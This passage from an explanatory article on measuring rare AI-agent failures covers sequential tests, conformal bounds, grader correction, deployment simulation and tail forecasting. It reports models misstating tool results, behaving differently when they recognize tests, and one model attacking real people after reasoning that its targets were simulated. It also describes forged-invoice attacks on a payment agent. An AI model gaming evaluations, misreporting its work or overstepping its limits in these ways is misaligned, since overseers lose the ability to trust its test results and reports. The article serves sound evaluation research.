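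One possible bet uses the ratio from Wald's sequential test, turned upside down, with the same failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. It multiplies the score by about 1.0009 after a clean run and by 0.1 after a failure. If the hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money under any stopping rule. The score therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 would have more than $1 on average. This is Ville's inequality:

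$$P(\text{score ever reaches }1/\alpha)\le\alpha.$$

With no failures, the score reaches 20 after 3,327 runs, 11% more than the fixed test needs. As in Wald's test, each failure takes 2,557 clean runs to offset. Betting everything on every run being clean would bring the score to 20 after 2,995 runs, the same number as in the fixed test, but a single failure would permanently reduce the score to zero.

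An evaluator can run an e-process for every possible failure rate and keep the rates whose scores have stayed below 20. This gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate. In Ameur and colleagues' simulation, all the intervals contained the true rate in 99.5% of evaluations, but they were wider. A simple formula in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) is valid at every check, but its upper limit after 3,000 clean runs is 5.8%, which is too high to be useful for rare failures. Simplifying the method can also lose the guarantee. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a simplified algorithm and warns that it does not, in general, give a valid confidence sequence.

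Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, apply the idea within a single run, to detect early that an agent is going to fail. After each step, another model, called the verifier, scores the agent's progress. The method then computes

$$M_t=\frac{\text{probability of these scores in a run that will fail}}{\text{probability of these scores in a run that will succeed}}$$

and raises an alarm if $M_t$ crosses a threshold. If the ratio were exact, a threshold of $1/\alpha$ would keep false alarms to a share $\alpha$ of successful runs. In practice the method has to learn the ratio from data, and with the learned ratio a threshold based on Ville's inequality produced too many false alarms on some datasets. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore record the highest $M_t$ in each of a separate set of successful runs, and set the threshold so that few of these runs would have triggered an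 alarm. By their formula, a 10% false-alarm limit requires at least 49 successful runs for this step.

The method was tested on six datasets of mathematics and general questions. On one of them, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, it flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores instead flagged 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones.

The guarantee covers false alarms, not missed failures. Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two hypotheses would control misses instead, but the evaluator would then need at least 49 failed runs to set the threshold. If one run in 1,000 makes an unapproved payment, collecting 49 such failures would take about 49,000 runs.

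E-processes also can't correct for dependence in the data. Ameur and colleagues require a single unchanged agent and independently drawn tasks, which rules out clustered tasks and updates to the agent during the test. Suppose the assistant always fails on 1% of tasks, and the evaluator runs 100 tasks 34 times each. The sample has a 37% chance of containing none of the tasks the assistant fails. In that case, the score passes 20 and seems to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, when the true rate is 1 in 100.

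### Guarantees that hold only on average

Conformal prediction is a popular way to get guarantees without modeling the agent. Suppose an evaluator scores a system on 99 tasks and then a new task arrives. If the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the system's result on the new task is equally likely to take any place in the ranking from best to worst. The system therefore has at least a 95% chance of doing no worse on the new task than its 95th best result on the first 99.

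Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, uses this to certify question-answering systems. The method samples several answers to each question and ranks them by frequency. On labeled questions, it records the rank of the first acceptable answer, and it uses these ranks to set how many top answers to keep for a new question. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, either the kept answers include an acceptable one or the method flags that the samples may not contain one. Mouzouni also reports a "reliability level", an estimate of how often the most frequent answer is acceptable, which ranged from 66.5% to 96.8% across five benchmarks and five models.

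The experiments used single questions, not agents that take many steps. The reliability level is an estimate, not a lower bound, and Mouzouni calculates that an estimate from one set of labeled questions is too high 40% to 47% of the time. Mouzouni therefore adds separate 95% lower bounds, which are 1.5 to 8.5 points below the estimates.

A conformal guarantee about the next run can be uninformative when runs are graded pass or fail. *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios* (Zhang and Kang, 2026) defines a certificate as the level of harm that 95% of earlier runs did not exceed. It scores each run of a coding agent 0 if safe and 1 if unsafe, and 14.2% were unsafe. Because that is more than 5%, the paper's formula should give a certificate of 1, which rules nothing out. The paper reports 15.4%, which would make sense only as a limit on the average failure rate, a different quantity.

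Even a sound guarantee of this kind averages over tasks. Suppose 1 in 2,000 requests includes a forged invoice, and the assistant pays every forged invoice without approval but never breaks the rule otherwise. Its failure rate is 0.05%, so the claim of at most 1 in 1,000 is true even though the assistant has no defense against forgery. The exchangeability assumption also holds, as long as the rate of forgeries stays the same.

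A claim about forged invoices needs its own evidence. The company would have to sample about six million runs from the log to get 2,995 with a forgery, so writing forged invoices and testing them separately would take far fewer runs.

A confidence level can also hide groups with low coverage. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) gives an example in which intervals contain the truth 95% of the time on average, but 99% of the time for nine-tenths of tasks and 59% for the rest.

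### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean runs that it passes. Suppose a language model grades the assistant's runs with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and the true failure rate is 0.1%. The reported rate is then

$$0.8\times0.001+0.01\times0.999\approx0.0108,$$

or about 1.1%. Of roughly 32 flagged runs in 3,000, only two or three are real failures.

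Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models. It solves the same equation for the true rate:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{reported rate}-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

The denominator must be positive, so the grader has to flag a larger share of failed runs than of clean runs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. The evaluator also needs accurate values for both rates. If the specificity in the example were 99.2% instead of 99%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.35%. If it were 98.8%, the result would be negative. Measuring specificity to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 human-labeled clean runs.

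The interval has to include this uncertainty too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, does this by resampling whole papers, drawing new values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and applying the correction to the result. It repeats these steps 10,000 times and takes the interval from the spread of the results. The same procedure would work for agents, with tasks in place of papers.

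For rare failures it is easier to have a person check all the flagged runs, which removes the false alarms but not the missed failures. If the grader catches 80% of failures, it takes 3,744 independent runs without a confirmed failure to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, rather than the 2,995 that would be enough if it caught them all. This holds only if the 80% applies to the failures the assistant produces. A grader that compares payments with the register cannot catch payments that follow a false approval entered by the assistant itself, so even a million clean runs would give no information about how often such payments happen.

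Measuring a grader's sensitivity requires known failures, which the evaluator may have to plant. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. For four types of fault, a judge model that saw only the user's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. These faults left the reply unchanged, and the judge flagged the original clean runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of those types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. Real failures may be subtler than planted ones, and a grader that passes such a test could still miss them, so the test is more useful for finding bad graders than for confirming that a grader is good.

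### Grading long runs

Graders have more trouble with long runs. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three models that judged web-browsing agents. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes on the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% on the longest third, which included runs cut off at a step limit. Length may not be the cause, and missing a success is a different error from missing a violation. But *AgentProcessBench* (2026) also found that on the longest quarter of tool-use runs, models got worse at judging individual steps and worse still at locating the first error.

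Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent had to get the customer's confirmation before placing an order, much as the office assistant needs approval before paying. In 100 conversations, its automatic quality check flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The usual correction can't help, because a reported rate of zero contains no information about how many failures the check missed. Defects spanning several turns were the hardest to catch, although the judge model had recorded many of them. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about problems with confirmations or the shopping cart. None of these notes affected the result, because the software counted only crashes and a few fixed tests as failures. An evaluator therefore has to measure the sensitivity of the whole grading process, including how it uses the judge's notes.

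A correction for the judge's errors that was estimated on one agent may also fail for another, because different agents produce different kinds of runs. Ameur and colleagues built a benchmark with four agents, partly from simulated data, and applied the standard correction using the judge's exact average error rates. The corrected success rates were still off by up to 24.5 percentage points, and they never put all four agents in the right order in 250 repetitions.

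They recommend having people check a random sample of runs instead. If a person checks run $i$ with a known probability $\varphi_i$, the estimated rate is the average over all runs of

$$\hat y_i+\frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}(y_i-\hat y_i),$$

where $\hat y_i$ is a prediction based on the judge's verdict, $y_i$ is the person's verdict, and $R_i$ is 1 if the person checked the run and 0 otherwise. With a 10% chance of a check, each error that a person finds counts ten times, to stand for the nine that nobody checked. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the people are right and the predictions for a run don't use that run's own human verdict. On the same benchmark, it reduced the largest bias to less than 0.3 points.

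Rare failures are harder to measure than the ordinary success rates in that experiment. Suppose people check every run that the grader flags, plus 300 random runs from the rest, and find no unapproved payment. If the company doesn't rely on the grader's sensitivity, this result supports an upper limit of only about 1% on the failure rate, because the unflagged runs could include failures that only people would recognize. A limit of 0.1% would require people to read nearly 3,000 complete runs, some with 200 tool calls. It would be cheaper for the company to have the approval register record who made each entry, in a log that the assistant can't edit, so that a program could find a false approval by looking it up.

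## Whether results from the test environment hold in deployment

Even with independent runs and a reliable grader, a limit on the failure rate applies only to the usage distribution and the environment that produced the runs. The company's 2,995 clean runs used tasks from the January log and test copies of the mailbox, ledger and approval register. In March, employees will give the assistant other tasks, and it will work on live systems. To apply the limit in March, the company needs the transport assumption, as it did for tests of milestones.

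A change in the mix of tasks is the easier part to handle. Suppose tasks of kind $x$ make up a share $t_x$ of the tests and $d_x$ of deployment, and fail with probability $p_x$ in both. If no kind is more than $c$ times as common in deployment as in the tests, then

$$\sum_x d_x\,p_x\le c\sum_x t_x\,p_x.$$

A limit of 0.1% therefore becomes 0.2% if no kind of task more than doubles its share. No value of $c$ is large enough for a kind that never occurs in the log. If 1% of March's tasks are of a new kind, such as invoices that arrive as voice messages, all of them could fail, and the limit rises to about 1.1%.

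This calculation assumes that a given task fails equally often in the test and in deployment. Checking that requires comparing test results with what happened after release.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI researchers made this comparison for models behind ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method they call deployment simulation:

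1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of the current model.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user. What remains is the prefix.
3. Let the new model write the next response.
4. Search the responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
5. Have a grader model classify the responses. The share in each category is the forecast for the new model.
6. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

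The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories, from sexual content to false claims of having finished a task. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4 they fixed the forecasts after its release, but before looking at how it had behaved in use. Some of those forecasts, per 100,000 responses, were:

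| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast rate of this behavior was 21 times too low. Chance can't explain the error, because at the true rate the roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment should have produced about 70 cases, and the forecast corresponds to three or four. A confidence interval around the forecast would have been narrow and would have missed the true rate.

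The simulation was better at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink than OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the five cases that separate them concern extremist content, where the challenging prompts showed a failure rate of 0.0% for every model and so gave no direction, which counted as a wrong answer. Across all tracked categories with changes that large, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

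Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, and the planned statistical test showed no advantage for it. Many rates barely changed between the two models, which favors a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That is some reason to use it, although an evaluator doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

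The study also supports a guarantee about kinds of misbehavior that nobody had listed. After release, the researchers searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind. A kind that occurs in 1 of 35,000 responses would appear 20 times on average in a sample of that size, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten unknown kinds this common, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%, provided that the search always finds a kind with ten or more cases. Under these assumptions, no new kind occurred in 1 of 35,000 responses or more, with 95% confidence. Williams and colleagues assume that the search is this reliable, and the only direct evidence is that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release when applied in retrospect.

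### Two sources of forecast error

To find out why forecasts missed, the researchers also let GPT-5.4 continue prefixes from its own deployment. If $r(A\to B)$ is the rate when model $A$ continues conversations from model $B$, and $r(A)$ is the rate when $A$ is in use, the error is a product:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{prefix error}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment error}}.$$

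Prefix error arises because people use the new model for different things, or because its conversations develop differently. Environment error arises because the test software differs from the real system. The largest misses came mainly from environment error. Without it, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the cause was a difference between their sampling software and the production software, and they have since removed that difference.

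The errors can also cancel. If old prefixes make a behavior look three times as common as it is, and the test environment makes it look a third as common, the forecast will be correct. The next forecast may be off by a factor of nine if both errors go in the same direction. A good match after one release is therefore weaker evidence than separate measurements showing that both errors are small.

If an earlier version of the assistant is already in use, the company can measure the environment error by running that version on January's tasks in the test copies and comparing the results with the January log. Unapproved payments are too rare for this, so the company has to compare common behavior that matters to the rule. If the assistant checked the register before 99% of real payments but only 90% of test payments, the test copies differ from the live systems in some way that affects how it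 handles payments.

ChatGPT conversations are easier to study than the assistant. The study regenerated only one response per conversation, and its ChatGPT data excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a long-running model after several incidents, and in explaining why, it writes that evaluations should match real use in the length of runs as well as the mix of tasks.

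### Simulating the tools

An untested assistant shouldn't act on live systems, because it could cause the very harm that the test is meant to predict. Yet nobody can restore every outside service to the state it was in on a particular day. Williams and colleagues had a language model write the tool results instead, and tried this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

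- the original run, so that an identical call could get an identical result
- the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could execute commands
- a searchable database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

Another model, the discriminator, then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of this help, the discriminator mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all of it, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 continued its own earlier runs with simulated tools, its misbehavior rates were also similar to those in real use.

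A simulator that scores 49.5% can still differ from deployment in ways that matter for a rare failure. It would get this score if it could be told apart from the real environment in 1% of runs and were indistinguishable in the rest, and 1% is ten times the assistant's tolerated failure rate. Suppose the real register times out in 1% of runs and the simulated one always responds. Nearly every simulated run looks right, but none contains the outage that might lead to a bad payment. The original run is also less useful when a new agent takes a different path, because the simulator then has to generate more of the results itself.

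Deployment simulation, like any other sample, can miss rare failures. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophe occurs once in 10 million conversations, so a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing it. They suggest sampling dangerous contexts more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as in importance sampling. But they say this would not be enough if a new ability causes the failure and old conversations rarely call for that ability. For example, if the company gives the assistant a new refund tool, the January log will contain no refund requests.

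Outside evaluators usually have no access to private logs, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, still accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones. They did not test a public substitute for agent runs. *How we measure alignment* (2026) now lists deployment simulation among OpenAI's regular alignment measurements.

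### Models that recognize tests

Real prefixes have another advantage, which is that they look less like a test. Williams and colleagues compared runs of GPT-5.2 in traditional evaluations and in real use, with three measures of how recognizable the tests were:

| Measure | Traditional evaluations | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call, asked to classify the run, labels it a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
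| The agent's reasoning mentions being in an alignment evaluation | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The agent reasons about how somebody oversees or grades it | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The second row covers only alignment evaluations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

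Newer models seem to consider even more often that they might be in an evaluation. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easier to monitor are weakening.

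If a model behaves differently when it takes a situation for a test, more runs don't remove the bias. Let $w$ be the share of test runs that the agent takes for tests, $p_T$ its failure rate in those runs, and $p_R$ its failure rate when it takes the situation for real. The measured rate approaches

$$w\,p_T+(1-w)\,p_R.$$

Suppose the office assistant judges 96% of test runs to be tests and never breaks the payment rule in them, but breaks it in 1% of the runs it judges to be real. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.04%, so it has a 30% chance of completing 2,995 test runs without a failure. A million test runs would give the evaluator an interval from about 0.036% to 0.044%. In deployment, where the assistant judges perhaps 5% of runs to be tests, the failure rate is 0.95%, about 24 times as high, and more test runs would not bring the interval closer to it.

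If the evaluator used only the runs that the assistant took for real, about 120 of the 2,995 clean runs would remain, enough for an upper limit of 2.5%. Collecting 2,995 such runs would take about 75,000 runs in total. Even then, the assistant may have suspected a test without writing it down, and the tasks that raise no suspicion may be unusually easy.

### From suspicion to changed behavior

A model can consider that it might be in a test and then reject the idea, or accept it and carry on as usual, so the figure of 96% does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in 96% of runs. An evaluator needs to know how much the belief changes the failure rate, and in which direction.

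Agents don't always behave better in tests than in deployment. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in tests and in similar real situations where they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six handled these less well in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured substantially improved the results when the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them when it was wrong. A model that guesses wrongly what a test is about can therefore look less safe than it is.

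Mentioning a test is enough to change how some other models behave. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a task that tempts agents to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one deliberately obvious task, and peralice calls the results tentative. But if the effect is real, an evaluator who observes 7% could be underestimating the rate in deployment by a factor of about five.

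Developers publish little about how much a model's behavior changes when it is aware of being tested. Anthropic looked for this effect in audits of Mythos 5.2 using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. A judge model classified 43% of transcripts as ones where awareness of a test had shaped a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the system card gives almost no information about how the choices changed.

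An agent can also cause harm because it believes that nothing around it is real. During a security test by AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible for the office assistant, because an assistant that pays an invoice on the grounds that "this is only a test" could make the same mistake on a live ledger.

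The evaluator can measure how signs of a test affect the agent's behavior by running the same tasks with and without them and comparing the failure rates. This works well for common behavior such as cheating but is expensive for rare failures. The evaluator needs about 23,500 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, which costs $235,000 in total at $5 a run. The comparison also measures only the effect of the signs that the evaluator thought to add or remove.

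### Extrapolating to a larger deployment

Suppose the test environment matches deployment perfectly. Deployment is still larger, so its riskiest task will probably be worse than any task in the tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how much worse. They estimate for each test prompt the probability $p$ that a response shows the harmful behavior, even if no sampled response does, and turn it into a score:

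$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in big samples, suggests a pattern for the riskiest prompts. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, its logarithm is often close to a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

The method fits this line to the ten highest test scores, then extends it to the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. That score is the forecast for the riskiest of $n$ prompts.

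For an example, suppose the line fitted to the assistant's test tasks puts the riskiest task in 100 at one in a million and the riskiest in 1,000 at one in 10,000. Ten times as many tasks divide $-\ln p$ by 1.5, from 13.8 to 9.2. Repeating the step gives the forecasts:

| Number of tasks | Failure probability of the riskiest task |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 464 |
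| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

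These results depend on measuring $p$ with little compute. In most of the experiments, the researchers chose one harmful text and had the model compute its probability in a single pass. An agent can break a rule in countless ways, so the evaluator would have to estimate $p$ by running each task many times. Measuring probabilities near 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 tasks takes at least 10 million runs, as many as the company's assistant makes in 83 years. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to get the probabilities for their forecasts, but only for single answers. If the evaluator can read token probabilities, a more practical score for the assistant would be the probability that it calls the payment tool at the next step of a scripted run.

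The forecast also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, that the line stays straight far beyond the data, and that the test set contains every kind of prompt that will be among the riskiest. The last assumption can easily fail. If 1 in 2,000 requests includes a forged invoice, there is a 61% chance that 1,000 test tasks contain none. The line would then be fitted only to tasks without forged invoices, even though about five of the next month's 10,000 tasks would include one.

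Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that such errors occur with real prompts. They took prompts that WildChat marks as toxic and scored each one by the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low. Fitting the line better cannot solve this if the scores of common prompts carry no information about rare ones.

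Their remedy is to change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, make the forecast from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. However, a model could also become more predictable by failing more often. In an early run without protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses a training signal only when following it would lower a task's risk.

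In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training on the same tasks reduced it by a factor of less than 6. For a program that navigates a grid with traps, the factor was 14, about the same as when the program was simply trained to perform better. Neither system resembles an office assistant with twelve tools. The largest language model had 8 billion parameters, and the forecasts covered only new tasks of the kinds used in training. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model can lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer. They checked 8,064 longer answers from a trained model for this and found no leaks.

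### Users and attackers who search for failures

All of these methods assume that the tasks in deployment don't change in response to the assistant's behavior. Jones and colleagues state that their attackers don't adapt. But people repeat what works, so a failure rate averaged over tasks no longer describes the risk.

In the earlier example, one in 1,000 wordings of a forged invoice fools the assistant every time it is used. A supplier who sends 50 invoices a day, each with a new wording, has an even chance of finding such a wording within 14 days. If the supplier then uses it on every invoice for the other 16 days of the month, the company makes 800 improper payments. Based on the measured rate of 1 in 1,000, the company would have expected between one and two from the month's 1,500 invoices.

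Users can do the same without bad intentions. Employees may notice that invoices go through faster when the request says "already approved", and start writing it every time. The January log can't include a habit that people develop in March in response to the new assistant. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that regenerating a single response may not capture how users and models adapt to each other, although simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments.

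The evaluator can still make a claim about attackers by treating a task and all of an attacker's attempts at it as one unit. Suppose an automated attack program gets 500 attempts at each of 300 tasks drawn from the log, starts afresh on each task, and never obtains an unapproved payment. With 95% confidence, the program would succeed on at most 1% of such tasks within 500 attempts. This claim allows for the program adapting within a task, which a per-run limit does not. The test requires 150,000 complete runs, which cost $750,000, and the claim does not cover a more capable program or a supplier who makes more than 500 attempts.

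### When an update voids the evidence

If the company changes the model, the instructions, the harness or a tool, clean runs of the old version don't support a limit for the new one. Training a model to make its failures easier to forecast also creates a new version, so the evaluator has to test it again.

When only one tool changes, the evaluator can reuse some of the old evidence. If the instructions and the tool's description stay the same, each old run is as probable as before up to the assistant's first call to the changed tool. Suppose 400 of the 2,995 clean runs called the mail search that the company has replaced. The evaluator can restore those 400 runs to the moment before their first call to it and let them continue with the new tool. If they all stay clean, the company has 2,995 clean runs of the new assistant for at most $2,000, instead of $15,000. A new language model changes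 the probability of every token from the start, so the evaluator can't reuse any part of the old runs.

The environment can change even when the assistant doesn't. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates in a typical category varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. They conclude that the most recent conversations probably make the best prefixes, which also means that forecasts become less accurate as they age.

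Real use eventually provides the most relevant evidence. If a month of deployment includes 10,000 independent runs and no unapproved payments, the upper limit on the rate of unapproved payments is 0.03% for that month's mix of tasks, without relying on a test environment. But any failure during that month costs real money, and the result may soon be out of date because the model may be replaced. In the ChatGPT data, records for GPT-5.1 begin on November 12, 2025, and records for its successor begin 29 days later.
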